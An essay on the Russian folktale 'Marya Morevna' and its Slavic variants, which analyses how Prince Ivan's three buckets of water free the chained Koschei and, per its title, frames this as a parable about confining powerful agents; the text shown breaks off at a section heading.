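# Marya Morevna and the chained Koschei: a Russian folktale about a small concession, and its use as a parable for AI

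## What happens in Afanasyev's tale

"Marya Morevna" is a Russian folktale about a prince who gives water to a chained prisoner and loses his wife as a result. The prisoner is Koschei the Deathless, a sorcerer who appears in many East Slavic tales (Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian), usually as the abductor of a bride or mother. Three buckets of water restore his strength, and he breaks his chains. The prince's mistake takes a few minutes, but he spends the rest of the story undoing it, during which he is killed, put in a barrel and later revived. Because the captive looks helpless and needs so little, the tale can also serve as a parable about confining powerful agents, including AI systems.

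The folklorist Alexander Afanasyev published the tale in his *Russian Folk Tales*, a collection of nearly 600 texts in eight volumes (1855–1863). He wrote down very few of them himself. About a third came from the archive of the Russian Geographical Society and some two hundred from the lexicographer Vladimir Dal, according to *Новое издание «Народных русских сказок» А. Н. Афанасьева*, a Soviet review of the 1984–85 edition. The tale is No. 159 in modern Russian editions but No. 94 in Afanasyev's own numbering, which Santos Marinas (2024) uses in *Myth and Immortality in Russian Folktales*. The number probably changed because the editors of 1936–40 moved many complete variants (recorded tellings of the same plot) from Afanasyev's footnotes into the main run of texts.

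The review also gives a reason not to read too much into single words. Afanasyev retouched the style of some tales, and editors who checked the surviving manuscripts found deeper changes than their predecessors had noticed. But he rejected a colleague's advice to merge several tellings of a tale into one composite, so No. 159 is probably one telling, though perhaps a polished one.

Scholars disagree about what Koschei's name means. Santos Marinas takes it to mean "he of the bones", which fits storytellers' descriptions of him as a bony old man or a skeleton. Others have connected it with an old word for a captive or slave, which would suit his being in chains when the story begins. Nazirov (1989), in *Истоки сюжета «Кащеева смерть в яйце»* ("Origins of the plot 'Koschei's death in the egg'"), rejects the second reading as a mistranslation. He adds that the name entered Russian tales only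 in the eighteenth century, and that the same figure was earlier called Karachun.

### Three weddings and a closet

Prince Ivan's dying parents tell him to give his three sisters to the first suitors who ask. One day a storm breaks over the palace, the ceiling splits, and a falcon flies in. It strikes the floor, turns into a young man and asks to marry the eldest sister. A year later an eagle comes for the second, and a year after that a raven comes for the third. Each time Ivan leaves the decision to his sister, and she accepts.

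After a year alone he sets out to visit them. On the way he comes to a plain covered with dead soldiers, and a survivor tells him that the fair princess Marya Morevna killed them. She receives Ivan at her tent and asks whether he is traveling by choice or against his will. He replies that brave men do not travel against their will. He stays two nights, they marry, and she takes him home to her kingdom.

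Then Marya decides to go to war again and leaves Ivan in charge of the household. She tells him that he may go everywhere and should keep an eye on everything, but must not look into one closet. The folklorist Vladimir Propp called this kind of order an interdiction. The Russian word for the closet is *chulan*, a storeroom or lumber-room, though retellers often turn it into a dungeon. Ivan cannot resist, and as soon as Marya has gone he runs to the closet and opens the door.

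### The three buckets

Inside, Koschei hangs from twelve chains. He asks Ivan to take pity on him and give him a drink, saying he has suffered there for ten years without food or water and his throat is completely dry. Ivan brings him a full bucket. Koschei empties it, says one bucket cannot quench his thirst, and asks for another. He drinks the second and asks for a third, and with the third his old strength returns. He shakes the chains and all twelve break at once. He thanks Ivan, tells him he has as much chance of seeing Marya Morevna again as of seeing his own ears, and flies out the window as a whirlwind. He overtakes Marya on the road and carries her off.

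There are three buckets in both the Russian text and the English translations. Readers who know the tale from summaries may remember twelve, which is the number of chains.

Koschei never asks Ivan to free him, offers no bargain and makes no threat. He may not even be lying, since the teller gives no reason to doubt his thirst. Ivan never touches the chains. He makes a small concession, which is something that requires little of the giver and looks harmless but gives a confined agent part of what it needs to get free. The teller mentions no change in Koschei after the first or second bucket. The first change Ivan could have noticed came with the third, which took Koschei past the threshold, the amount of regained strength at which the restraints fail.

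The teller also doesn't explain who chained Koschei or why, why Marya keeps him in a closet, or why Ivan must not look. There is no sign that she told her husband there was a prisoner in the house. She evidently knew who was in the closet, because when Ivan later finds her at Koschei's, she asks why he disobeyed her, looked inside and let Koschei out.

Marya Morevna destroys armies, so the natural guess is that she captured Koschei herself. Nazirov offers some support for this. In a Belarusian tale, a warrior named Mar'ya-Mar'yana refuses Koschei's courtship, beats his army and takes him prisoner, and Nazirov thinks the Russian heroine's odd patronymic grew out of that doubled name. This may well be the missing backstory, but it comes from a different telling. In No. 159, neither Ivan nor the listener learns who captured Koschei.

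English translations also differ in small ways that matter here. In *Márya Moryévna*, Leonard Magnus's 1916 version, Koschei first asks for "something to eat", whereas in the Russian he asks for a drink. Magnus also changes the whirlwind to a flash of lightning and the buckets to gallons. The Russian *vedro* is a pail, and it was also a liquid measure of a little over twelve litres. By that measure Koschei drinks about 37 litres, whereas three British gallons are less than 14. Both amounts are superhuman, and Ivan does not remark on how much Koschei drinks.

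### Two reprieves and a killing

Ivan weeps, packs and goes after his wife. He visits his sisters in turn and leaves each brother-in-law a piece of silver to remember him by: a spoon, a fork and a snuffbox. He finds Marya on the third day after the last visit. Koschei is out hunting, and Ivan and Marya run away.

On the way home Koschei's horse stumbles and tells him that Ivan has taken Marya Morevna. The horse says they could sow wheat, wait for it to ripen, harvest and grind it, bake bread, eat it, and still catch the runaways. Koschei catches them but lets Ivan live. He says he forgives Ivan this time because Ivan gave him water, and will forgive him a second time, but will cut him to pieces at the third attempt.

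Koschei says he is sparing Ivan for his *dobrota*, the everyday Russian word for kindness. Magnus translates it as "doughtyhood", which makes the reprieve sound like a mark of respect between fighters. Russian storytellers call any dashing young man a *dobry molodets*, literally a "good youth". Magnus regularly translates this phrase as "doughty youth", and he seems to have used the same sense for the noun. The rest of Koschei's sentence shows that he means kindness, since it refers to Ivan giving him a drink when he was a thirsty prisoner. An older English translation does print "kindness".

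So Koschei knows that he owes Ivan something, but he alone decides how much. When he first captures Ivan, he announces that he will pardon him twice in return, but he keeps Marya.

The second attempt goes like the first, except that this time Koschei's horse says they could grow barley, brew beer from it, drink it and sleep, and still catch the couple. Koschei takes Marya away again. Before the third attempt, she warns Ivan that Koschei will hack him to bits, but Ivan accepts this because he cannot live without her. Koschei chops Ivan up, as he had promised, puts the pieces in a tarred barrel with iron hoops, and throws it into the sea.

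At the brothers-in-law's palaces the silver turns black. The eagle drags the barrel ashore, the falcon fetches the water of life, and the raven fetches the water of death. In Russian tales the water of death joins the pieces of a body together, and the water of life then revives it. Ivan gets up and says he has slept a long time.

### The better horse

Three times Ivan has simply taken Marya and run. Now he asks her to find out where Koschei got his horse. She picks her moment, and Koschei tells her. Beyond a river of fire lives Baba Yaga, the witch of Russian tales, who owns a mare that flies round the world every day. Koschei once herded her mares for three days without losing any, and she paid him with a foal. He crossed the river with a magic handkerchief: three waves to the right raise a high bridge. Marya passes all this on to Ivan, then takes the handkerchief and gives it to him. (In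 Magnus's version Ivan takes it himself, which loses a little of her part in the business.)

Ivan is starving on the road, but he spares a bird's chick, a hive's honey and a lioness's cub when the animals beg him to and promise to repay him. Baba Yaga's house stands inside a ring of twelve poles, eleven of them with human heads on top. She offers him the same terms she gave Koschei. If he herds her mares for three days, she will give him a horse, but if he loses even one, she will put his head on the twelfth pole.

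The mares bolt every day, the second and third times on Baba Yaga's instructions. Each time Ivan sits on a stone, cries and falls asleep. Birds drive the herd home for him the first day, wild beasts the second and bees the third. On the last evening the bee advises him to leave at midnight without waiting for his wages, and to steal a mangy colt that he will find rolling in the dung. Ivan does so, and once across the river he waves the handkerchief only twice to the left. This leaves a bridge too thin to hold Baba Yaga, who falls through it into the fire.

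The colt grows into a magnificent horse, and Ivan comes for Marya a fourth time. When Koschei asks his horse whether he can catch them, it says that God knows, because Ivan's horse is now the better one. Koschei chases them anyway and, surprisingly, catches up. He jumps down with his sabre ready, but Ivan's horse kicks him in the head and breaks his skull. Ivan finishes him off with a club, burns the body on a pyre and scatters the ashes. Marya takes Koschei's horse, and the couple visit Ivan's three brothers-in-law, feast with each of them, and go home.

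Santos Marinas gives a different account of the death, in which Koschei's own horse kicks him and Ivan finishes him with a sword. The translations do not support this account, though in other variants Koschei dies because his own horse throws him.

### The tale types, and why there is no egg

Folklorists classify recurring plots, or tale types, by number in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther (ATU) index. "Marya Morevna" combines several of these types. The sisters' weddings and the helpful in-laws are ATU 552, "The Girls Who Married Animals". The search for Marya is ATU 400, about a husband looking for his lost wife, and the bird, the bee and the lioness are the grateful animals of ATU 554. The contest with Koschei is ATU 302, usually titled "The Ogre's Heart in the Egg". Jack Haney, who translated Afanasyev's complete tales into English, called this combination of types traditional for the story.

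The title of ATU 302 refers to the external soul, a life or death that its owner keeps outside the body so that nobody can kill him directly. Santos Marinas describes the best-known Koschei tale, which is No. 93 in Afanasyev's numbering, next to this one. On an island stands an oak with a chest buried under it. In the chest is a hare, in the hare is a goose, and in the goose is an egg that contains Koschei's soul. The hero breaks the egg and Koschei dies.

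The idea is old and widespread, and the object is not always an egg. Nazirov's parallels include the Egyptian tale of Bata, who hides his heart in an acacia flower, and the Greek Meleager, who dies when his mother burns the log on which his life depends. In *Death Objectified, Life Affirmed*, Glassford (2018) is struck that Koschei's death is an object rather than an event, and she traces this to the uncertainties of peasant life in late Tsarist Russia. Her reading does not fit No. 159, in which Koschei's death is an ordinary event.

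Cataloguers file No. 159 with the egg tales mostly because they recognise a subtype, 302/2 or 302C, in which the hero overcomes the sorcerer with a magic horse. This subtype is found among Slavic and Hungarian storytellers. In both forms, the captive woman coaxes a secret out of Koschei, and the hero uses it to find the thing that will beat him. In the egg tales the secret is where Koschei's death is, while in this one it is where his horse came from. Not all cataloguers agree with the classification, and one Soviet edition of Afanasyev listed only types 552, 400 and 554 for the tale.

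Nazirov also has a historical explanation. He observes that a number of Russian variants of type 302 have lost the egg completely, and that the search for an abducted woman has taken its place. He believes the two motifs once meant the same thing, the capture of the sun or the spring by a god of winter. The winter god is much more speculative than the observation about the variants, since Nazirov reconstructs a myth of prehistoric Arctic peoples largely from tales that collectors wrote down in the last few centuries. It is also possible that the horse version never had an egg.

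The teller never explains how a villain called the Deathless can die of a kick and a clubbing. The pyre may reflect some worry that he might not stay dead. Santos Marinas compares it to the pre-Christian Slavic practice of cremation, which people thought was the only way to get rid of the restless dead. That would explain why Ivan goes to the trouble of burning Koschei after he has already broken his skull.

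## How the prisoner gets free in other versions

In many versions besides Afanasyev's, a husband gives a drink to his wife's prisoner. According to Andreas Johns, who has written on Koschei, the Swedish folklorist Carl Wilhelm von Sydow treated the scene as the mark of a Slavic oikotype, a form of a tale type peculiar to one region or people. In this form, the hero ignores a warning about a door, gives water to the captive ogre behind it, and loses his wife to the ogre. Hungarians tell the story this way too, so "Slavic" is a slightly narrow label.

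*Srbská ľudová rozprávka Zlatna jabuka i devet paunica v celoslovanskom kontexte* (Rišková, 2013), a Slovak dissertation on a Serbian tale and its relatives, compares about ninety Slavic variants of the episode. In the standard form, the prisoner asks for a drink three times and often promises the hero a life or a kingdom in return. Tellers change nearly every part of this form, and the Komi and Mari, two Finno-Ugric peoples of Russia, have versions of their own.

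| Telling | Prisoner | What frees him | Warning to the hero | What the hero gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, Kraków region | Dragon in four shackles | Three glasses of water | Do not give him water | The promise of a "world" for each glass |
| Komi, "Ivan's Life" | Twelve-headed dragon on a chain | Two kegs of vodka | Do not open the twelfth door | One failed rescue without punishment |
| Mari, "Ivuk" | Prisoner chained inside a rock | Deer meat | None | Death, until his brothers-in-law revive him |
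| Albanian, "The Three Brothers and the Three Sisters" | Half man, half iron | A royal pardon | None | Nothing |
| Russian, a variant in Afanasyev's notes | Twelve-headed serpent on iron hooks | A touch of the serpent's own blood, and a breath | Do not look inside | The promise of three rescues from death |
| Serbian, "The Golden Apple-tree and the Nine Peahens" | Dragon in a barrel | Three cups of water | Do not open the twelfth cellar | One pardon |
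| Serbian, "Bash Chelik" | Winged man in chains | Two cups to drink and one over his head | Do not open the ninth room | The promise of a life for each cup |

### The prisoner and his jailer

Among West and South Slavs the prisoner is usually a dragon, and even Russian tellers do not always choose Koschei. Ivan Khudyakov, a nineteenth-century collector, published two tales with different prisoners. In one, Koschei has spent 15 years in the castle of a warrior princess called Anastasia the Beautiful. In the other, the heroine is Marya Marevna, plainly the same woman as Afanasyev's, but the prisoner is a giant snake, chained to the wall behind a door to which she gives Ivan a silver key.

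The manner of imprisonment also varies, and is sometimes gruesome. Rišková lists Khudyakov's Koschei among several Russian prisoners who boil in a cauldron or in pitch. The Hungarian Black Eagle King hangs nailed to a cross in a castle belonging to the hero's father-in-law, and introduces himself before begging for water. In a Belarusian telling, the heroine's father has fixed the captive to the wall with six nails, including one through the forehead. A hero who finds a prisoner suffering like this has an obvious reason to pity him, even if he has been told not to open the door.

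Some tellers also say who locked the prisoner up, which No. 159 leaves out. In a tale from the Rusyns, an East Slavic people of the Carpathians, the captive tells young Janchi that the father of Janchi's lady nailed him there a hundred years ago. In a version from Transcarpathia, the old tsar nailed up the dragon because it wanted to carry off Olena, the heroine. In a Belarusian tale, the dragon had wanted the heroine earlier, but her mother was stronger and shut him away.

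In two tales told by Matvei Korguev, a storyteller who lived near the White Sea, the prisoner won't say who he is until the hero helps him. In "Koschei the Deathless", Ivan must release the man in the cauldron or give him a little water. In the other tale, the prisoner makes the same offer to a peasant's son, who gives him a drink. The fire under the cauldron goes out and all the chains fall apart. The prisoner then explains that he is a warrior under a spell cast by the hero's wife and her mother.

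In one Bulgarian version, the jailers are a group of warrior women that includes the hero's wife. The others tell him that they had fought for twelve years to catch the dragon, but only after it has taken her, when the explanation comes too late to help.

In a few versions the prisoner is recaptured. In another Bulgarian version the escaped dragon doesn't get the wife, because she beats him in a fight and locks him up again. In a telling from the White Sea coast the prisoner is a devil in a box with a cross and a gospel on top. The hero's brothers-in-law finally catch him, return him to the box and put the cross back on top.

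### What it takes to free him

Water is the usual gift, and scholars have proposed mythological reasons for it. Afanasyev thought the chained Koschei was a storm cloud in the grip of winter, which drinks its fill in spring, breaks loose and covers the sun. Rišková treats this idea as a product of the mythological school, which looked for ancient myths behind folktales. The Serbian scholar Veselin Čajkanović thought a demon regains its strength by touching its own element, and concluded that the captives in the two Serbian tales must originally have been water demons. His idea fits "Bash Chelik" rather well, since the last cup of water in that tale is poured over the prisoner's head.

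Neither theory explains vodka or deer meat well. In Slovak versions the prisoner often drinks wine, and in one Belarusian tale Koschei asks for three loaves and three buckets of water to share with his horse. Perhaps tellers simply needed something that a decent person would find hard to refuse.

The prisoner may also ask for less when the hero is reluctant. In a tale from Vyatka province, in northern Russia, a monster tells Ivan that if he will not free it, he could at least throw it an armful of hay. Ivan says he doesn't grudge hay, and throws it. A Ukrainian dragon lying under a stone asks Ivan to help him lift it "if only with one little finger". In a Czech version by the writer Božena Němcová, Prince Silomil thinks it unwise to untie the king of fire, but the king begs for just a moment's relief, and Silomil takes pity on him and cuts the chain with his sword. The prisoners describe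 these as small concessions, but moving the stone or cutting the chain frees them completely.

In a few tellings the prisoner needs no gift. Fedor Kabrenov, a storyteller from Pudozh in Karelia, had Ivan release Koschei "with the press of a button". A Siberian storyteller known as Magai also used a button, in two tellings from the late 1930s. His prisoner is a robber called Nightingale. In one version the hero touches the button by accident and the fetters drop off. In the other he has just freed everyone else from the dungeon, and he decides it would be no bad thing to free the robber as well. The button is presumably a modern addition, but like the buckets, it lets a tiny effort have a disproportionately large result.

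In a 1950 telling from the Vologda region, opening the door is enough to free Koschei. He jumps out, remarks that there is plenty on the shelves but no water, and carries off the hero's mother. In the Albanian tale, which has no door or drink, a king is pardoning prisoners to celebrate his daughter's wedding, and the bridegroom insists that he include the half-iron man. The king agrees, and the prisoner leaves with the bride. The release is public and legal, and the bridegroom breaks no rule by asking for it.

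Tellers also differ over whether the restraints fail all at once, as in No. 159, or one at a time. In Pavol Dobšinský's nineteenth-century Slovak version, "The Sick King", a dragon drinks wine and then tears its chains apart. Rišková believes that three Slovak storytellers recorded between 1930 and 1947 took the tale, directly or indirectly, from Dobšinský's book, but in all three of their versions something gives way after each drink. In one, the shackles fall first from the dragon's hands, then its waist, then its feet. Němcová made the opposite change to her model, a Hungarian tale printed in 1825, in which the Flame King gets two cups of wine and one of water and loses an iron hoop with each. She replaced the hoops with the single chain that Silomil cuts. Since this detail can change in either direction within a few retellings, it is weak evidence of a version's age.

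### Warnings and rewards

The heroine usually hands the hero her keys, tells him not to open one room, gives no reason, and goes off to war or to church. Sometimes she adds a threat. In a Bulgarian version, the wife says she will kill her husband if he opens the door.

The Polish tale in the table is the main exception. Its hero, Karolek, knows exactly which act to avoid and does it anyway. His wife, who has chained the dragon herself, tells him not to give it water if it asks. It asks, and he gives it three glasses. The teller doesn't explain why, but Rišková finds the text very brief and carelessly told, so the omission may mean little.

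At the other extreme, the hero gets no warning. The Mari hero Ivuk finds a huge rock with a door in it while wandering in a forest. In the second of Magai's tellings, the princess never warns the hero about the button because it does not occur to her that he would touch it. A Kondopoga tale of 1884, which Magai probably knew, reverses the usual roles. Ivan says that no good will come of opening the little barn, and the princess replies that she is afraid of nobody and opens it.

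In a related group of Slovak tales, the hero finds the captive dragon and leaves it where it is. A woman lets it out, and she and the dragon then try to kill the hero.

The prisoner's promises vary roughly by region. Rišková finds that West Slavic prisoners tend to offer the hero extra lives or parts of the world, while East Slavic ones offer him a "death", meaning that they will spare him one, or an added age of life. She regards all these as forms of the same promise, to grant a life or forgive a killing. Afanasyev's Koschei therefore looks unusual in promising nothing beforehand, though the two reprieves he grants are ordinary. The serpent in Afanasyev's notes, by contrast, immediately offers to save Ivan from death three times if Ivan will dip a finger in his blood and breathe on him.

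### Two Serbian tales

Vuk Karadžić, a collector of Serbian folklore, published the two versions that show these differences most clearly. In "The Golden Apple-tree and the Nine Peahens", a prince marries a queen who can take the form of a peahen. When she goes out for a walk, she leaves him the keys to twelve cellars and warns him that he will lose his head if he opens the twelfth. He opens the others, hesitates at the last, and goes in.

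He finds a large barrel with an open bung-hole and three iron hoops around it. A voice from inside calls him brother and says it is dying of thirst. He pours in a cup of water, and one hoop bursts immediately. The voice repeats its plea in the same words, he pours in another cup, and a second hoop bursts. After the third cup the barrel falls to pieces and a dragon flies out, catches the queen on the road and carries her off.

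Each cup bursts one hoop, so the prince can watch the restraints fail. He also knows less than Ivan about what he is helping, because he has heard only a voice. The dragon promises him nothing. When the prince first tries to take his wife back, the dragon lets him go because the prince gave him water in the cellar, and tells him not to return if he values his life.

Right after this disaster the prince sets out and meets a stranded fish, a trapped fox and a trapped wolf. Each begs him in God's name for help and calls him brother, much as the dragon did. He frees all three, and they later save his life when he has to herd a witch's mare. The teller evidently did not think the prince should have learned from what happened in the cellar to leave captives alone.

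The prisoner in "Bash Chelik" is called True Steel, which is roughly what the title means. A king goes hunting and leaves his son-in-law the keys to nine rooms, but lets him open only eight. The prisoner sits in the ninth, with iron on his legs up to the knees and on his arms up to the elbows. Chains run from four columns to a ring around his neck. Water flows through a golden pipe into a basin in front of him, with a jewelled mug beside it, but he cannot reach either.

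True Steel offers the prince another life for a cup of water. The prince likes the idea of having two lives and gives him the water. He asks the man's name and turns to go, but True Steel offers a second life for a second cup, and the prince accepts again. He is already fastening the door when True Steel calls him back with a third offer, this time for water poured over his head. As soon as the water touches True Steel, every chain breaks, and he spreads his wings and flies off with the prince's wife.

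The prisoner offers a life for each cup, though he drinks only two cups. Unlike the dragon's hoops, his chains show no sign of weakening until the last cup. The prince has two clear chances to stop and even begins to take them, but each time the offer is new and the previous cup seems to have done no harm.

The king doesn't explain who the prisoner is until he comes home, when he says that he lost many soldiers and spent a lot of money catching True Steel. He advises the prince to find another wife. The prince refuses, partly because he thinks a man with three lives can take risks, and he uses the same argument to persuade his wife to run away with him.

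True Steel keeps his promise of extra lives, but only as pardons. Each time he catches the prince, he recalls the promise, forgives him one life and takes the wife back. When the lives run out, he kills the prince, whose brothers-in-law revive him with water from the River Jordan.

### The captive who helps

In tales of type ATU 502, a boy frees a captive wild man and gains a powerful protector. The best-known is the Grimms' "Iron John". Huntsmen keep vanishing in a forest until one of them drains a pool and finds a wild man with rust-brown skin at the bottom. The king puts him in an iron cage, forbids anyone to open it on pain of death, and gives the queen the key. The king's young son lets his golden ball roll into the cage, and the wild man will return it only if the boy opens the door. The boy refuses twice. On the third day he says he doesn't have the key, and the wild man tells him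 it is under his mother's pillow.

The wild man drives a harder bargain than Koschei ever does. He holds on to a boy's toy and talks him into stealing from his mother. But when the boy cries that he will get a beating, the wild man lifts him on to his shoulders and takes him into the forest. Later he supplies the boy with a horse and soldiers and helps him win a princess.

Afanasyev's collection has Russian tales of this type at Nos. 123–125, and No. 125 is very close to "Marya Morevna". In it, a king has long imprisoned a little old man with iron hands, a cast-iron head and a copper body. The old man calls the small prince over to the prison and begs him for a drink. The boy knows no better and brings him water, and the old man escapes at once. The king banishes his son, and the old man later repays the boy.

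At the prison door, the hero could see little difference between these captives and Koschei. Iron John is dangerous and opening his cage is forbidden, and in No. 125 a drink of water is again enough to free the prisoner. Honesty does not distinguish them either, because True Steel keeps his promises.

The clearest difference is in what the captive wants. Koschei and his counterparts want the hero's wife, and in the Transcarpathian and Belarusian tellings they wanted her before anyone chained them up. The boy in ATU 502 has no wife to lose. He also ends up on the captive's side, because his father, the king who built the prison, will punish him. Iron John is a king whom a spell had turned into a wild man. The boy learns this at his own wedding, when Iron John arrives with a great retinue and gives him all his treasure.

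## What Ivan's mistake was

When Ivan finds Marya at Koschei's, she asks why he disobeyed her, looked into the closet and let Koschei out. The translations by Ralston, in *Russian Fairy Tales*, and by Magnus, in *Márya Moryévna*, agree on this. She doesn't mention water or pity. Ivan could have answered that she never told him who was in there, but he asks her to forgive him and forget the past, and suggests that they run away while Koschei is out.

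Marya Morevna is the only character who judges what Ivan did, and she wasn't in the room when he did it. There are at least four things he might have done wrong. He opened a door that his wife had told him to leave alone, he didn't know what was behind it, he took pity on the prisoner, and he went on to give him a second and a third bucket of water. For each, we can ask whether Koschei would have escaped without it.

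### The order and the missing reason

Ivan would not have met Koschei if he had stayed out of the closet, but his disobedience alone did not free Koschei. Marya had told him only not to look. If he had looked and shut the door again, he would have fully broken her order, and Koschei would still have been hanging there. Koschei got free because Ivan gave him a drink, which Marya had never forbidden. Her order kept Ivan one step away from that act, but once he was through the door, he had no further instructions.

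Propp, in *Morphology of the Folktale*, uses Marya's order as his first example of an interdiction. He analysed a hundred of Afanasyev's tales as a fixed sequence of "functions", meaning actions defined by what they contribute to the plot. The interdiction is the second function and its violation is the third. In the seventh, which the English translation calls "complicity", the victim falls for a trick and unwittingly helps the enemy. Propp remarks there that "interdictions are always broken" and that victims always accept deceitful proposals. Ivan's giving Koschei water fits this function rather well, except that Koschei may really be thirsty, so his request may not be a trick.

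In Propp's scheme, the first seven functions set up the villain's crime, so Ivan opens the door because Koschei must be free for the plot to continue. This seems right as an account of storytelling, and it is a reason not to read too much into Ivan's character. But the fact that characters in tales always break prohibitions tells us little about how people treat rules, since a tale in which the husband leaves the door shut would hardly be worth telling.

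Propp also notes that when elders in these tales send children out to the field or the forest, the children who obey get into the same trouble as those who disobey an order to stay at home. This counts against obedience as the moral. Opening a forbidden room doesn't always end badly, either. Ralston mentions a Greek story in which the room holds a golden horse and a golden dog, which help the man who lets them out.

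Ignorance is harder to test as an explanation. If Ivan had known that the prisoner was a sorcerer and that water would restore him, he would have had a good reason not to fetch any. He might still have fetched it, as Karolek does in the Polish tale despite an explicit warning. But unlike the bare order, that reason would still have applied after he disobeyed.

Marya deserves some of the blame for this, but Ivan could have done more to find out. Abassy (2020), in *W niewoli u Kościeja Nieśmiertelnego albo „Samotność silnych kobiet”* ("Enslaved by Koschei the Deathless, or 'the loneliness of strong women'"), points out that he never asks why Koschei is in the closet or why Marya has left a prisoner without food or water for ten years. He had time to ask, since a prisoner who had survived ten years could presumably have survived a little longer. Koschei overtakes Marya while she is still on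 the road, so Ivan could probably have ridden after her. Koschei's survival was also a clue, because no ordinary man lives ten years without water.

### Was pity the fault?

Ivan would not have given Koschei the first bucket of water without pity, so pity also passes the test. But the tale does not treat it as a fault. Marya doesn't reproach Ivan for it, and Koschei twice spares his life because of it. The animals that Ivan later spares save him at Baba Yaga's, so the second half of the story contradicts the lesson that pity is dangerous.

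Propp's scheme shows how easily a hero could confuse the two situations. In many tales, a character called the "donor" tests the hero and then gives him magical help. In one standard test, a prisoner begs for freedom, and Propp's first example is the little metal man of No. 125. Propp suggests that an animal's plea for mercy may be a special case of the same test. Koschei's plea therefore looks very much like the start of a scene in which the hero is rewarded for his kindness.

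Koschei's request still differs from those of the animals. The bird, the bee and the lioness ask Ivan to leave them as they are, and he misses a meal by agreeing, whereas Koschei asks him to change something. The twelve chains can hold Koschei only while thirst keeps him weak, and they all break as soon as he has his strength back. Ivan probably doesn't realize that by relieving the thirst he is removing part of the prison.

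This also makes the prison cruel. Whoever built it relied on no kind person ever going in, but Marya left a kind man in charge of the house.

### The third bucket

If Ivan had stopped at two buckets, the chains would have held, at least for that day. So failing to stop also passes the test, and stopping then was his last chance to prevent the escape.

Three of the four faults were therefore necessary, and ignorance may have been too, so the test cannot single out one fault. Most accidents likewise need several things to go wrong. I think Ivan's mistake is best summarised as treating each bucket as a separate favour and never asking what the water was doing to Koschei.

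A gift to a prisoner is a small concession if the giver loses almost nothing by it, expects no harm from it given the evidence he has, and leaves the prisoner closer to the threshold than before. The prisoner's gain must also last, so that the next gift adds to it. The third bucket is a small concession too, even though it frees Koschei, because a gift is judged by how it looks beforehand.

Suppose Koschei starts with a strength of 1, each bucket adds 3, and the chains hold until his strength reaches 10.

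| | Koschei's strength | Further strength needed to break the chains | What his keeper sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first bucket | 1 | 9 | A prisoner in chains |
| After the first | 4 | 6 | No change |
| After the second | 7 | 3 | No change |
| After the third | 10 | 0 | All the chains break |

A keeper who judges each bucket by its visible effect sees no harm until the last one. He may then blame the third bucket, but it added no more strength than the others did. If Koschei had drunk only that bucket, his strength would have been 4 and he would have stayed in chains.

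A third bucket can be riskier than the first two even if they did no harm, though it is natural to expect the opposite. Suppose the keeper doesn't know the threshold. He thinks there is an even chance that water can never free Koschei, and that otherwise the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 2 to 10. The first bucket then has a 1 in 6 chance of freeing him. If nothing happens, the keeper's confidence that water is harmless should rise from 50% to 60%, but the risk from the second bucket is 1 in 5. If nothing happens again, his confidence should rise to 75%, but the risk from the third bucket is 1 in 4.

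So he is right to feel more confident, even though each bucket is riskier than the last. The first two buckets have ruled out the low thresholds, so if a threshold exists, it must now be close. This result depends on the assumptions. If the keeper had expected any threshold to be very low, the risk could fall after the first bucket.

Suppose three iron hoops hold Koschei instead of the chains, and they burst at strengths of 4, 7 and 10. His strength rises as before, but the keeper gets two warnings, because one hoop bursts after the first bucket and another after the second. The barrel in the Serbian tale works this way, and the prince still pours the third cup, which suggests that a warning is of limited use to someone who doesn't ask what it means.

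Small concessions that add up to disaster do so by changing the prisoner who receives them. This differs from a slippery slope in the usual sense, where giving once makes the giver likelier to give again, perhaps because he has got used to it or finds it awkward to refuse. People sometimes use the phrase more loosely, for any series of small steps towards disaster.

A slippery slope and a build-up of strength can each happen without the other. If three strangers each brought Koschei one bucket, unaware of the others, he would still become strong enough to break out, although nobody had given twice. A keeper could also slide into giving more and more to a prisoner whose strength faded every night, and the chains might hold for ever.

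The tale clearly shows concessions adding up, since Koschei's strength returns only after he has drunk all three buckets. The evidence that each concession made the next one easier is much weaker. Koschei does use the first bucket to ask for the second, and it may be harder to stop halfway through helping someone than to refuse at the start. But the teller never says that Ivan hesitated over the first bucket or gave the later ones more readily.

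### Storms, winter and the word for a captive

Some scholars interpret the scene in ways that suggest Ivan may not have made a mistake at all. Afanasyev, for instance, thought the chained Koschei was a storm cloud held by winter. If he was right, Koschei's release represents the thaw, and Ivan is not to blame for it.

Some evidence supports this. Koschei flies off as a whirlwind, and Ralston summarizes a related tale in which the hero's three sisters marry the Wind, the Hail and the Thunder instead of three birds. But in No. 159 the falcon, the eagle and the raven, who are on Ivan's side, also arrive in thunderstorms. Bad weather seems to accompany any powerful visitor, so it is weak evidence of who Koschei is.

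Nazirov interprets Koschei as winter, mostly on the evidence of names. Karachun, Koschei's supposed earlier name, was also a Slavic word for the winter solstice and its festival. He derives Marya Morevna from Marena, a figure associated with death that people burned to mark the end of winter. Since he needs Marya to stand for spring, he has to suppose that what Marena stood for changed at some point. He also reports the historian Boris Rybakov's view that the Slavs had no goddess called Marena, only a doll that they made in order to destroy it.

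Afanasyev reads Koschei as winter's prisoner, while Nazirov reads him as winter itself, locked up in this tale by the spring figure. A scene that can support two opposite readings is probably not strong evidence for either.

If Koschei's name came from a word for a captive, that would matter more for judging Ivan. Kornilyev (2013) sets out the evidence in *Психоанализ образа и мотивов Кощея Бессмертного* ("Psychoanalysis of the image and motives of Koschei the Deathless"). In *The Lay of Igor's Campaign*, a medieval Russian epic, the poet calls the enemy khan Konchak a "pagan *koshchei*", a word that modern versions translate as "slave". In a little-known tale, Koschei is a Russian warrior. Greedy princes betray him, he spends three hundred years in a foreign ruler's dungeon, and his name supposedly means "captive" in a Turkic language.

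Kornilyev is not convinced that the name means "captive", because Koschei is a prisoner only briefly, in one episode, and the tale of the betrayed warrior has no parallels. The linguist Max Vasmer connected the name with the word for bone, and treated the old word for a captive as a separate word that happens to sound the same. The link to bone still leaves the meaning open. Ralston notes a related verb that can mean to turn to bone, to petrify or to freeze, so the name might refer to a bony body or to the effect of frost. Kornilyev also discusses a derivation from *kosh*, which he says first meant a master and later wealth. He finds this better supported than "captive", and it would suit the rich and miserly Koschei of other tales.

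Nazirov complains that deriving Koschei's name from a word for "captive" encouraged scholars to read the story as class struggle, with Koschei as a rebel slave like Spartacus. On that reading, Ivan helped a wronged man, and his pity would need no excuse. But even if the derivation is correct, it wouldn't show that Koschei's captivity was unjust.

### The closet as somebody's mind

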